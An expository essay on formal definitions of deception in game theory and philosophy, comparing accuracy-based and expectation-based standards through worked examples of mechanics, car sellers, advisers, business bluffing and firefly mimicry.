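A less accurate belief does not harm every listener. Sobel (2023) builds a family of definitions on this point in a set of slides, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*. He pairs each measure of distance from the truth with a class of listeners. One belief is further from the truth than another by that measure exactly when no listener in the class does better with the first belief and at least one does worse.

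Suppose a car won't start and the mechanic knows the battery is at fault. The owner suspects the battery, the fuel pump and the starter motor. The table shows what the owner would believe after each of four things the mechanic might say, and whether each is more deceptive than "Try the battery first" by three of the measures.

| What the mechanic says | Battery (true) | Pump | Starter | Strong | Proportional | Kullback-Leibler |
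|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try the battery first" | 50% | 25% | 25% | | | |
| "I doubt it's the battery" | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| "Try the starter first" | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | no | yes | yes |
| "Hardly the pump. Try the starter" | 40% | 5% | 55% | no | no | yes |

Strong deception is the most demanding measure, and it covers every listener. "I doubt it's the battery" cannot help the owner more than "Try the battery first", whatever he is trying to decide.

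Proportional deception is the new name for the main definition in the earlier article. It harms listeners who have one right action in each state and gain nothing from any other. For example, an owner who will replace only one part replaces the wrong one after hearing "Try the starter first." But another owner might only be deciding whether to order a pump, which he thinks is worthwhile if the chance of a pump fault is above 20%. "Try the battery first" would make him order one needlessly. "Try the starter first" saves him that money, so it is not strongly deceptive.

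A message counts as Kullback-Leibler deception if another message would have given the truth a higher probability. The name comes from a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This definition fits listeners who divide a stake among the possible states and have logarithmic utility, a common assumption about bettors. "Hardly the pump. Try the starter" is deceptive by this definition because it leaves the battery at 40% rather than 50%. It isn't proportionally deceptive, since the odds of the battery against the pump rise from 2:1 to 8:1. An owner who cares a lot about pump faults and very little about starter faults might now leave the pump alone and correctly replace the battery.

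Binary-action deception applies to a listener who will accept or reject some proposal. It depends only on the probability he gives to the states in which accepting would be right. A message is more deceptive when it raises that probability if accepting is wrong, or lowers it if accepting is right. For the owner deciding about the pump, "I doubt it's the battery" is deceptive because it raises the probability he gives to a pump fault to 37.5%. Both pieces of advice to try the starter lower that probability, so neither is deceptive.

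Sobel suggests choosing the measure according to the decision the listener faces. Binary-action deception suits a customer deciding whether to buy, and proportional deception suits one deciding which product to buy. For a customer deciding how much to buy, he proposes another measure, under which an exaggeration is deceptive if a milder exaggeration was available. No measure is best for every purpose, because when a measure can rank more pairs of beliefs, its guarantee covers fewer listeners. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, the abstract of a later talk, describes the same research programme, but no full paper seems to have appeared yet.

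These results answer the complaint that "further from the truth" is too vague to use. They also make the standard harder to follow, because a mechanic who doesn't know what the owner is deciding can't always tell which of her answers would deceive him. She can avoid the problem by telling him everything, if he will believe her. Sobel notes that large penalties for deception can help listeners by forcing speakers to reveal everything. But if the two parties settle into babbling instead, both can end up worse off, and when disclosure is expensive, the penalties may drive firms out of business.

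### Skyrms's definition and Martínez's objection

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that also covers animals and bacteria, which may have no intentions. According to Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation*, Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one, or lowers the probability of the actual state. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender also does better than if the receiver had known the truth. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains that signals that benefit the sender will recur, so the benefit condition separates systematic misleading from accidents, much as intention does in definitions written for people.

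Skyrms measures a signal's effect against the listener's prior, and his test for misleading signals is very broad. The blog post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* points out, following Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, that merely ruling out one false state raises the probability of any other false states that remain.

Skyrms illustrates the definition with a game that can be retold with a heating engineer. A boiler has one of three equally likely faults, and only the engineer knows which. Repair A cures fault 1, repair B cures faults 2 and 3, and a new burner cures faults 1 and 2. Each cell gives the engineer's payoff and then the householder's:

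| Fault | Repair A | Repair B | New burner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The engineer wants to sell burners. In the equilibrium that suits her best, she gives the same signal for faults 1 and 2 and a different one for fault 3. When the householder hears the shared signal, repairs A and B each have an even chance of working and are worth 5 to him on average, so he buys the burner, which is certain to be worth 8. She gets 10 every time, and he averages 8.67. When the boiler has fault 1, the shared signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because it raises the probability of fault 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 and she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the householder knew the fault.

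In another equilibrium, she gives one signal for fault 1 and a different one for faults 2 and 3. She then averages 4.67, and the householder gets 10 every time.

Martínez asks us to judge the whole arrangement and not the single signal. In information theory, a sender and a receiver are an encoder and a decoder who together build a channel from states to actions. Here they want different things from the channel, so they have to compromise. He describes one that lies exactly halfway between the two equilibria:

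- For fault 1, the engineer recommends repair A 30% of the time and a burner 70% of the time.
- For fault 2, she recommends repair B 70% of the time and a burner 30% of the time.
- For fault 3, she always recommends repair B.

If the householder follows the engineer's advice, she averages 7.33 and he averages 9.33, so each gives up half of what they could lose. Yet when she recommends a burner for fault 2, the probability he gives to fault 2 falls from 33% to 30%, and she earns 10 instead of 2. Skyrms's definition counts this as deceptive too. Martínez finds it awkward to call the engineer manipulative when she and the householder could have designed the arrangement together to be as fair as possible. He adds that if she manipulates the householder by withholding information, the householder can equally manipulate her by refusing to buy burners.

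Changing the measure of accuracy doesn't remove the difficulty. In the engineer's favourite equilibrium, the shared signal raises the probability of the true fault from 1/3 to 1/2, so in that respect it informs the householder. A signal lowers that probability only in the fairer compromise. Sobel's definition has the same difficulty. Under it, an engineer who recommends a burner for fault 1 deceives the householder in the compromise, because "repair A" would have told him exactly what was wrong, but she doesn't deceive him in her favourite equilibrium unless he would have believed some signal that she never sends there.

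Skyrms's defenders can accept much of this. Martínez says that he doesn't contest the definition, and that misleading someone for one's own benefit is an important part of what we mean by deception. He objects to the language of manipulation and conflict. An arrangement can be fair overall even if some of the signals in it deceive, just as the searcher does well to consult witnesses although some of them lie to him. A householder with fault 2 who buys a burner he didn't need may not care that the engineer's recommendations are fair on average, especially if he has only one boiler and so few chances to benefit from that average.

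They can also reply that the engineer has enough signals to serve the householder well. If she had only two signals for three faults, she would have to group some faults together, and nobody could blame her for that. But in the equilibrium she prefers, her signals carry 0.92 bits of information, and exactly the same amount would be enough to give the householder his best outcome every time. Instead, she groups the two faults he most needs to tell apart.

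*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts that calling a single signal a lie may assume too much, but still distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals shaped to control someone else's decision. A reader's comment under the post suggests how to tell them apart. If most people use a code in a way that helps anyone who takes it at face value, the few who use it to steer others stand out. This comparison works for a trade in which most engineers diagnose boilers honestly, but Martínez's compromise has only one engineer and one code, so there is no honest majority to compare her with.

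## Judging a speaker against what the listener expects in equilibrium

By Eilat and Neeman's standard, the heating engineer in Martínez's compromise deceives nobody as long as she keeps to the percentages the householder expects. If he knows that she recommends a burner for 30% of the boilers with fault 2, each of those recommendations leaves him with the belief he should have under the arrangement. She would deceive him if she recommended a burner for one of the other 70%.

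Eilat and Neeman begin with lies that nobody believes. Alice tells Bob it is midnight while they are standing outdoors at midday. On another day, she walks out of the dentist's office and says she has just had the best time of her life. Neither remark changes what Bob thinks, and Eilat and Neeman hold that dishonesty makes the speaker worse off only to the extent that it undermines beliefs. They conclude that one can "arguably" judge deception only against what the listener expects in equilibrium.

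### A cost for departing from the expected strategy

In their model, the sender's strategy, σ, assigns a message to each state. If the strategy is random, the sender privately observes the result of a lottery along with the state, so there is always one particular message, m, that she should send. If she sends a different message, m′, she pays a cost of deception:

c(m′ | m, σ) = α · d(p(m′), p(m))

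Here p(m′) is the belief that her message induces, p(m) is the belief she should have induced, and d is the distance between them. The number α, which is zero or more, measures how much deceiving people lowers her payoff. In the car game, d is the difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to the car being good. The words themselves don't matter, because if the seller and the buyer swapped "good" and "bad", each deception would lower the seller's payoff by the same amount as before.

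A strategy is credible if the sender never gains by departing from it. In every state, and for every other message m′, this must hold:

payoff from m ≥ payoff from m′ − α · d(p(m′), p(m))

Only credible strategies can be part of an equilibrium, so in equilibrium nobody deceives or incurs the penalty for deception. The penalty still matters, just as a fine can matter even if it deters everyone from the offence. If a seller would gain by departing from a strategy, the buyer knows it and won't believe that she is following it. Eilat and Neeman interpret an equilibrium as a social norm of communication, and α as how disturbed a conscientious sender would be if she misled someone who relied on the norm.

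### The scrupulous car seller

Suppose again that a third of the cars are good, and that the seller says "good" for all of these and for a share q of the bad ones. The buyer then believes that a car is good with probability 1/(1 + 2q) after hearing "good" and zero after hearing "bad". When the seller's strategy is to say "bad", saying "good" instead would gain her a sale worth 1 and lose her α/(1 + 2q). Her strategy is therefore credible if α is at least 1 + 2q.

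She would like q to be as large as possible, up to one half, because the buyer stops buying above that. If α is 1, she can't call any bad cars good, so she reveals everything and sells a third of her stock. If α is 1.5, she can call a quarter of the bad cars good and sell half of her stock. If α is 2, she can call half of them good and sell two thirds.

| α | Share of bad cars called good | Belief after "good" | Chance that he buys after "good" | Seller's average payoff | Buyer's mistakes |
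|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1 car in 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | none |
| 1.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 car in 6 |
| 2 or more | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 car in 3 |

These payoffs match Eilat and Neeman's general formula for this game. When the prior is below one half, the seller can earn at most the prior multiplied by the smaller of α and 2.

In the first row, by contrast, α is below 1, and even complete honesty isn't credible. If the buyer always bought on hearing "good", a false "good" would gain the seller 1 and cost her at most α. He therefore has to buy only some of the time, which he is willing to do only if he is indifferent between buying and not buying. This requires him to believe that the car is good with probability exactly one half. So she calls half the bad cars good, and he buys on hearing "good" with probability α/2, which makes her gain from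 a false "good" equal to its cost.

This depends on the buyer choosing at random with exactly the right probability, although he has no reason of his own to do so. If he always bought when indifferent, a seller with an α of 0.99 would earn nothing, while a seller with an α of 1 would earn 1/3.

In an earlier version of the paper, Eilat and Neeman tell the same story about a candidate for public office. There is a one-third chance of a looming crisis, and voters will elect her if they think a crisis is at least as likely as not. She would like to announce a crisis whenever there is one, and half the time when there isn't. But if α is 1, a false alarm would win her an office worth 1, and she would lose only 1/2 for it, because it would raise the voters' belief in a crisis by only one half. The voters realise this and don't trust her to keep to such a strategy. The best strategy they will believe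 is to tell the truth, so they benefit from their mistrust.

If the candidate could bind herself in advance, she could use the strategy she prefers. Economists call this ability full commitment, the standard assumption in the literature on Bayesian persuasion that followed a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. A car seller would have full commitment, for example, if she handed the labelling to a machine that the buyer could inspect. With an α of 2 or more, she does just as well without the machine. An α of zero gives ordinary cheap talk. Eilat and Neeman therefore treat α as a measure of how far the sender can commit.

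This also explains why the seller is never worse off with more scruples. They subtract nothing from her payoff in equilibrium, and a larger α makes more strategies believable, so she can choose the one she likes best from a larger set.

### More scruples, less information

When α rises from 1 to 2, the seller minds deceiving people twice as much. But the buyer goes from making no mistakes to getting one car in three wrong, which is no better than if he had ignored her. By the expectation standard, she is honest if she follows the policy he expects, even if that policy tells him nothing useful.

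Full revelation is credible for every α of 1 or more, so her scruples don't force her to tell the buyer less. He does worse because Eilat and Neeman look for the equilibrium that is best for the sender. If he could choose the equilibrium, he would choose full revelation however scrupulous she became. The seller's best equilibrium isn't unique. When α is between 1 and 2, she could earn just as much by calling half the bad cars good while he bought with probability α/2. In those equilibria he learns the same amount at every α, but he does better in the ones in the table.

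The result also depends on what the seller wants. Suppose the buyer always buys and pays a price equal to the probability that the car is good, and the seller's bonus is the square of the price. She now prefers one confident buyer and one pessimistic buyer to two lukewarm ones, so she would like to reveal everything. If the buyer believes a car called "good" is good with probability p, she gains p² and loses αp by calling a bad car good. So p can't be larger than α, or she would be tempted to call every bad car good. With an α of 1 she can reveal everything. To keep p low enough, she has to call an eighth of the bad cars good when α is 0.8, and half of them when α is 0.5. Eilat and Neeman prove more generally that when there are two states and the sender's payoff curves upward in the receiver's belief, fewer scruples mean less information and can only hurt both parties.

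So as a seller becomes more scrupulous, she may tell the buyer less if she wants to keep him partly uninformed, and more if she wants to inform him.

### Counting the deceptions

The seller with an α of 1.5 and 300 cars calls 50 of her 200 bad cars good, as the buyer expects. She deceives him about none of the 50 by Eilat and Neeman's definition, but about all of them by Sobel's, because he thinks each has a two-thirds chance of being good when she could have told him it was bad.

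Now suppose she gives in to temptation and calls 100 bad cars good, while he still expects 50. Sobel would count 100 deceptions, and Eilat and Neeman would count 50.

It is hard to say which 50. Anyone who knows a car's condition and how buyers interpret her words can apply Sobel's definition to that car. To apply Eilat and Neeman's, one also has to know how her private lottery came out for it. Someone who watched her for years could notice that she says "good" too often, but a customer who has bought one bad car can't tell whether she deceived him or he was unlucky. This makes it awkward to interpret α as damage to her reputation, as Eilat and Neeman suggest, because her customers would need some way to catch her. Their other interpretation, a bad conscience, avoids this difficulty because she knows what she should have said.

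The definition can also count a true statement as deception. Suppose the car is bad and the lottery has come out "good", but the seller tells the buyer the car is bad, and he believes her. Under her strategy, he should have thought there was a two-thirds chance that the car was good, and he now thinks there is none. Because the distance between two beliefs is the same in both directions, she has deceived him by 2/3 and incurs a cost of 1.

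This makes no difference to the results, because a seller who wants sales would never do it. But it is hard to accept as an account of deception, since she told him the truth and he ended up with an accurate belief. Penalizing her only for departures that move his belief away from the truth could repair the formula, but it would make the truth part of the standard again, which Eilat and Neeman wanted to avoid.

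Eilat and Neeman's standard is sometimes more lenient than Sobel's, for a good reason. They assume that a receiver interprets an unexpected message as one of the expected ones. A writer who uses the same stock phrase as everyone else therefore does nothing wrong, and we don't have to guess how readers would react to a letter that nobody writes.

### The letter writer with a conscience

Eilat and Neeman also add their penalty for deception to the Crawford-Sobel model. The letter writer wants the reader to overestimate a student's quality by b, but her payoff now falls by α times the difference between the estimate she produces and the one she should have produced.

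Suppose she reveals every student's quality exactly and the reader believes her. If she exaggerates by a small amount x, she gains 2bx − x² and loses αx. She therefore has no reason to exaggerate if α is at least 2b. If b is 0.1, for example, she can reveal everything when α is at least 0.2.

If α is smaller than that, she can only place students in groups, and in her best equilibrium each group is a continuous range of quality. With no cost of deception, the midpoint of two neighbouring estimates has to be b above the boundary between the groups. The cost of deception makes her less willing to move students up. In her best equilibrium the midpoint only has to be b − α/2 above the boundary, as if her bias had shrunk by α/2. The number of groups is the smallest whole number that is at least

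√(1/4 + 1/(2b − α)) − 1/2

For a b of 0.1, this gives:

| α | Number of groups | Boundaries | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 or more | every value separate | | 0 |

Here a more scrupulous writer tells the reader more, and both are better off. She would like him to overestimate every student, but his estimates have to be right on average, so she can't achieve that for all of them. Vague letters only make his estimates less accurate, which she dislikes as much as he does. So before she knows which student she will write about, she would choose for his estimate to be exactly right.

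Kartik's writers reveal most students' quality exactly and group the best ones together. That can't happen here, because the penalty for raising an estimate by 0.1 is the same for every student. Eilat and Neeman point out that a writer who can reveal quality exactly in one part of the scale can do so everywhere.

Even in this friendlier setting, a faithful writer may not be informative. With a large enough α, any grouping is credible, including one that puts the weakest and the strongest students together and everyone else in a second group. The measure of distance also matters, and in this model Eilat and Neeman use the difference between the average qualities that the reader expects. If a writer should have said "either brilliant or hopeless" and says "certainly average" instead, the reader's estimate may be the same, and she has deceived him without penalty. This measure is reasonable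 if he only needs an estimate, but not if he is looking for someone brilliant.

### Guilt about disappointing the listener

Other economists have based the cost of deception on guilt. In a theory that Battigalli and Dufwenberg published in 2007, a person feels guilty to the extent that someone else ends up with less than he expected. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, write the speaker's utility as

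her own payoff − g × max{0, what the listener expected to get − what he got}

where g is her sensitivity to guilt. The theory has some experimental support. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found behaviour consistent with people trying to live up to others' expectations in order to avoid guilt.

Under this theory, a person can lie with a clear conscience if the listener expects it. The poker player Phil Hellmuth has written that he never lies outside poker. But when his opponent Johnny Chan guessed what cards he had just held, Hellmuth named a hand he hadn't had. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that Chan probably expected him to lie. If so, Chan had already allowed for any money such lies would cost him in the long run, so he wasn't disappointed and Hellmuth felt no remorse.

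This resembles Eilat and Neeman's view, which they also connect with the literature on guilt, but the two costs can differ even when the speaker does exactly what the listener expects. Later models of guilt in communication use what the listener expects after hearing the message. In the car game, a buyer who believes with probability p that a car is good expects to lose 1 − p when he buys it. If the car is bad, he loses 1, which is p more than he expected, so his disappointment is p.

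Take a seller with a g of 1.5 who calls a quarter of her bad cars good. The buyer's belief after "good" is 2/3, so she feels guilt of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 about each bad car she sells him. This cancels her gain from the sale, so she doesn't mind whether she calls a bad car good or bad, and her strategy is an equilibrium. The buyer hears the same words and has the same beliefs as when α was 1.5. But that seller had a clear conscience and earned 1/2, whereas this one feels guilty about every bad car she sells as good and is left with 1/3. Guilt depends on how the car turns out, so it is closer to the accuracy standard than its definition in terms of expectations suggests.

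Loginova's *Four Essays on Strategic Communication* (2012) added guilt to the Crawford-Sobel model. As in Eilat and Neeman's version, more guilt has much the same effect as less bias. With a bias b of 0.1 and two groups of students, the boundary between them moves from 0.30 to 0.40 when the guilt parameter rises from 0 to 18. But however strong the guilt, the writer never reveals every student's quality.

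The reason lies mainly in how much a small deception hurts the writer, rather than in what the reader expects. If she exaggerates by a tiny amount x, the reader's loss is only x². In Loginova's main example, the writer's guilt grows with the square of that loss, so it is negligible compared with her gain, which is roughly proportional to x. In Eilat and Neeman's model, her disutility from deceiving is also proportional to x, so it can outweigh the gain. Their result about full revelation therefore depends on this assumption of proportionality.

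### Evasion, and a ban on explicit lies

Khalmetski (2013), in *The Hidden Value of Lying*, studied how guilt affects advisers who earn a commission if a client invests. The investment is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and the adviser sometimes knows which. Advisers differ in how strongly they feel guilt, and the client can't see how strongly his adviser feels it.

An adviser who has bad news but wants the commission can say "It's good" or "I don't know". If enough advisers really don't know, the client may invest after either answer. But "I don't know" raises the client's hopes less, so the adviser feels less guilty when the client loses money. Khalmetski (2019), in *Evasion of Guilt in Expert Advice*, argues that a model in which an adviser's dislike of a lie depends on its literal size would be hard to apply in such cases. For example, a doctor's possible diagnoses have no natural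 order, so we can't say how far a false one is from the truth. An expert can also often convey the same thing with a euphemism.

The 2013 model has two main equilibria. In the first, advisers with bad news who want the commission say "It's good". In the second, they say "I don't know". Suppose the client gains $2,000 if the investment turns out well and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, and the adviser knows which will happen half the time. For each dollar of disappointment, an adviser feels guilt worth somewhere between nothing and a dollar, with every value equally likely. If the commission is $900, the model gives these results:

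| | Advisers lie outright | Advisers evade |
|---|---|---|
| Client's expected gain after the message | $700 | $50 |
| Disappointment if he loses $1,000 | $1,700 | $1,050 |
| Advisers with bad news who get him to invest | 53% | 86% |
| Client's average gain overall | $618 | $536 |

Suppose a regulator imposes a large fine for provable lies. The fine can apply to "It's good" if the client invests and loses money, but not to "I don't know", because nobody can show what the adviser knew. With these numbers, the fine moves everyone from the first equilibrium to the second. This leaves the client worse off, because more advisers felt too guilty to deceive when doing so required an outright lie.

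The opposite happens if the commission is only $500. In the first equilibrium, half of the advisers who don't know the answer now tell the client that the investment is bad, because they are afraid of disappointing him. This is also a lie, and it costs him money, since the investment is worth making on average. When "I don't know" becomes an acceptable answer, only a sixth of them do this, and his average gain rises from about $563 to $604. Khalmetski finds in general that a move from lying to evasion hurts the client if the commission is above some threshold and helps him if it is below. If advisers nearly always know the answer, a ban can instead lead clients to stop investing when they hear "I don't know".

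Banning explicit lies can backfire by encouraging evasion when commissions are large, which is probably the case that most worries a regulator who wants to protect clients. Fewer literal lies therefore don't necessarily mean better-informed clients. This result doesn't support the expectation standard in particular, because the adviser's guilt depends on how badly the investment turns out.

### Does disbelief settle what to compare beliefs with?

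Eilat and Neeman start from the observation that Alice can't deceive Bob if he doesn't believe her. Sobel accepts this but still compares beliefs with the truth. The observation shows that we have to know how the listener interprets a message before we can tell whether it deceived him, but it doesn't follow that we should compare his belief with the one he would have had if the speaker had done what he expected.

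We also don't need Eilat and Neeman's standard to explain why exaggeration can be harmless when readers expect it. Bertomeu and Cheynel compare the employer's estimate with the candidate's own. In their model, an employer who knows how much candidates exaggerate on average subtracts that amount, so this part of the exaggeration deceives nobody.

The two models also differ on who would want honesty enforced. Eilat and Neeman prove that a heavier penalty for deception never hurts the sender, whereas Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that in their model it always does. In their example, a candidate's CV mixes ability with luck. With the same numbers as before, including a weight of 1 on the lying penalty, raising the weight on the deception penalty from 0 to 1.5 increases her expected loss from the two penalties together from about 0.13 to 0.47. She can't avoid deception by keeping to the expected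 strategy, because the employer's estimate is still sometimes wrong and she is penalized for the error. Her CV also becomes more informative, so each extra point on it raises his estimate by two thirds of a point instead of half a point, which tempts her to exaggerate more. So a seller in Eilat and Neeman's model might pay to be bound by a strict code of conduct, while this candidate would lobby against one.

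A better argument for the expectation standard is that the expected strategy provides an answer, already known to both parties, to the question of how accurate a belief the speaker owes the listener. Anyone who uses the accuracy standard must still decide this, and Sobel's answer, the most accurate belief that any available message could have produced, can be very demanding. If the householder has agreed to the engineer's percentages, it is natural to think that the engineer owes him those percentages and no more.

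But people can expect something without agreeing to it. In equilibrium, the buyer only has to predict the seller's behaviour correctly. He may expect her to call half her bad cars good because he knows what car sellers are like, and he may resent it. Suppose every seller in a town has an α of 2 and describes every car truthfully. Over the years, they all switch to the other credible strategy and call half their bad cars good. The buyers now make as many mistakes as they would if they ignored the sellers. Yet by Eilat and Neeman's standard, the sellers deceived the buyers only while the buyers' expectations were catching up.

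## Whether a falsehood that everyone expects can deceive

If accused of dishonesty, those car sellers could answer that everyone in town knows how sellers talk. Albert Carr's 1968 article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" defended business in general this way. He held that a falsehood stops being one when all sides understand that nobody expects the truth. Lee (2006), in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes Carr's comparison with poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing a friend. Carr thought that "most bluffing in business might be regarded simply as game strategy".

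By the expectation standard he is right, provided that business people bluff about as often as others expect them to.

### Knowing that people bluff

When a guilty defendant pleads not guilty, the plea seems to deceive no one, because nobody takes it as evidence of innocence. Theology of Work, a Christian website about working life, lists such pleas among the bluffs that seem acceptable because everyone knows the rules.

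Poker players know the rules too, but a bluff works only if the opponent can't tell that it is one. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. Her opponent can pay $100 to see her cards, and he wins $200 if she is bluffing. If he knows that one such bet in three is a bluff, paying and folding are equally good on average, so he may well fold the better hand. He would then be wrong about her cards despite knowing how often such bets are bluffs. As Sobel points out, bluffs succeed because opponents lack information, and even rational opponents associate large bets with good hands. Carr's argument requires everyone to recognise each bluff, but he is entitled to assume only that everyone knows bluffs occur.

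Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, adds that poker players mostly bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card. In business, people usually have to say something false to bluff. Carson's example is a man who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept for his house, though he would take $80,000.

Carson agrees that this typically isn't a lie. On his definition, a liar must warrant, or guarantee, the truth of what he says. Ordinary statements carry this guarantee, but a negotiator's claim about his own lowest price usually doesn't. The definition doesn't require anyone to believe the lie, or the liar to hope that they will. A witness who denies under oath that he was at the scene of a crime, knowing that a video camera recorded him there, expects to fool nobody, but Carson still calls his testimony a lie. The jury may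 have expected the denial, but that doesn't release him from his oath.

Carson also considers an argument that bluffing is harmless. If the buyer believes the seller's claim, he can't complain that the seller is misrepresenting anything, and if he doesn't believe it, the seller can't profit from it. Carson rejects the second half, because a trusting buyer might believe the claim for a few minutes, panic and make a rash offer, or his reaction might show how badly he wants the house. Carson concludes that bluffing about one's position is usually permissible when one has good reason to think the other party is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise. The custom of the trade is not enough to justify bluffing a buyer who is being straightforward.

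Carson cites work by Dees and Crampton showing that people generally condone misstatements about one's own lowest price, but not about facts such as the condition of the goods. He recalls haggling over a used car when a second salesman, across a nearly empty showroom, picked up a telephone and dialled. The phone on the first salesman's desk rang at once, and a "Mr. Smith" apparently offered $3,500 for the same car. An invented rival buyer is a false claim about the facts, even if everybody knows that car salesmen do such things.

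### A firefly that imitates a mate

In the blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, Zack Davis examines the same defence using fireflies, which have neither oaths nor trade customs. A firefly is exploring a new area. The area contains a possible mate with probability 1/3, a predatory firefly of another species with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash. Then predators begin to imitate the flash and eat the fireflies that approach. Over many generations the prey adapt, and respond as if they had applied Bayes's rule to the new situation. If every predator now flashes, the probability of a mate after a flash is

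(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

| What the prey has seen | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A flash, before the prey adapt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness, before the prey adapt | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A flash, after the prey adapt | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Darkness, after the prey adapt | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we take a flash to mean "a mate is here", the first predator to flash counts as deceptive by all three standards. The signal is false, it lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to zero when a predator is present, and the prey expected predators to stay dark.

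After the prey adapt, the two standards give different results. The flash is still false by the fixed standard if it still means "a mate is here". It no longer deceives by the expectation standard, because the predator does what the prey expect and leaves them with the belief they should have.

Under the accuracy standard, whether the flash deceives depends on what we compare it with. The flash raises the prey's probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so compared with the prior it informs the prey. Sobel's definition compares it with what else the predator could have done. If the predator can only flash or stay dark, flashing doesn't deceive the prey, because darkness would make the prey rule out a predator. If the predator could also give a double flash, which the prey would recognise as a predator's, an ordinary flash would leave the prey with a probability of 1/3 on the truth and 2/3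 on error when a more accurate belief was possible. By Sobel's definition the predator then deceives the prey by not using the double flash, even though the prey sees the same flash and has the same belief in both cases.

Whether the flash deceives also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we only distinguish "mate" from "no mate", the predator's flash lowers the probability of the truth from 2/3 to 1/3, even after the prey adapt. A reader commenting under the post similarly argues that the prey approaches because its belief about mates moves in the wrong direction. The coarser division seems right for a firefly that only has to decide whether to approach. The flash is also deceptive by Sobel's binary-action measure, because it raises the probability that approaching is right when approaching is in fact fatal.

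Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, share Skyrms's view of deception in outline but reject his broad test for misleading signals. They don't count the adapted flash as misleading, because it leaves the prey closer to the truth. The flash raises the probability of a predator, and it also makes the three probabilities more accurate overall. Their Brier score, which adds the squared errors in all three, falls from 1.06 to 0.89. In effect, the flash correctly signals that either a mate or a predator is present, but not which one. In a passage that Davis quotes, Fallis and Lewis grant that this seems deceptive but class it with sneaky behaviour such as not revealing the whole truth.

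Davis cares more about explaining why we want to talk about a "mating signal" at all than about keeping a tidy definition. Calling the flash two parts mating signal and one part lure would describe the information better. But the predators' use of the flash depends on the mates' use, and not the other way round. Mates would find each other more safely if the predators stopped flashing. If the mates stopped, a flash would always mean a predator, so the prey would stay away and predators would have no reason to flash. Davis compares deception to a hole, which can't exist without some material around it.

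The imitation also harms prey that have adapted perfectly. Suppose finding a mate is worth 1 to a firefly and meeting a predator is worth −1. When only mates flashed, approaching every flash had an average payoff of 1/3 per area. Now that predators flash too, the payoff is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. Approaching is still the best policy, and the prey judges the odds correctly, but the signal is worth half as much to it as before. Comparing the prey's belief with the prior doesn't reveal this loss, because the prior was even worse.

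Fallis and Lewis seem to have changed their minds. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they call mimicry a prototypical example of animal deception. They still say that the receiver learns something true, namely that it faces either the real thing or a mimic. To explain how it is nevertheless misled, they offer a new account of what signals mean. *Deception as Mimicry* goes further and treats deception in general as mimicry.

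All this assumes that the prey adapt, which they may not. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, model senders who report a coin toss truthfully or falsely and receivers who believe or disbelieve them, with directly opposed interests. Lying spreads while most receivers are believers, and belief declines while most senders are liars, so in an infinite population both rise and fall forever. In a finite population, where players copy more successful peers, the cycling ends when each side has only one strategy left. The senders can all end up as liars and the receivers as believers, who are then wrong every time but have no disbelievers to copy. A receiver who disbelieved would do better, but the model never introduces one.

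### Taking a signal's meaning from cooperative use

Davis explains the asymmetry by drawing on Skyrms and Barrett's *Propositional content in signals* (2019). They distinguish the information a signal carries, which depends on everyone who sends it, from its content, which makes it true or false. They determine the content by looking only at contexts in which sender and receiver have the same interests. For the fireflies, these are encounters between the prey and possible mates. In those encounters, flashes come from receptive mates, so a flash means that a receptive mate is present. A predator that flashes therefore sends a false signal, however many predators do the same.

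Skyrms and Barrett think people who compile dictionaries tacitly follow this rule. "Wolf" doesn't get its meaning from boys who cry wolf, nor does "Louis Vuitton" from vendors of fake plastic handbags, even if they account for most uses of the name.

They also use a model based on capuchin monkeys to show how a sender might learn to lie without destroying the code. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give false alarm calls, which scare a dominant monkey away from food. In the model, a sender and a receiver first learn by trial and error which call goes with a predator. The sender then gets chances to take the food by giving the alarm when no predator is near. A predator is present half the time, and a safe chance to lie comes up a quarter of the time. If the sender takes every chance, the alarm is right two times in three, so the receiver still does best to flee. In simulations the sender typically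 learned to lie, succeeding about 90% of the time, and the alarm kept its meaning. If chances to lie were much more common, the lies eventually undermined that meaning.

Skyrms and Barrett give the literal standard a source of meaning in how signals are used, whereas Sobel has to assume a common language from outside the game. If all the fireflies swapped flashing and darkness, the meanings would swap too, so relabelling could not turn honest signallers into liars. And because only the cooperative part of the game determines what a signal means, a predator's false flash would not become true if other predators began flashing too.

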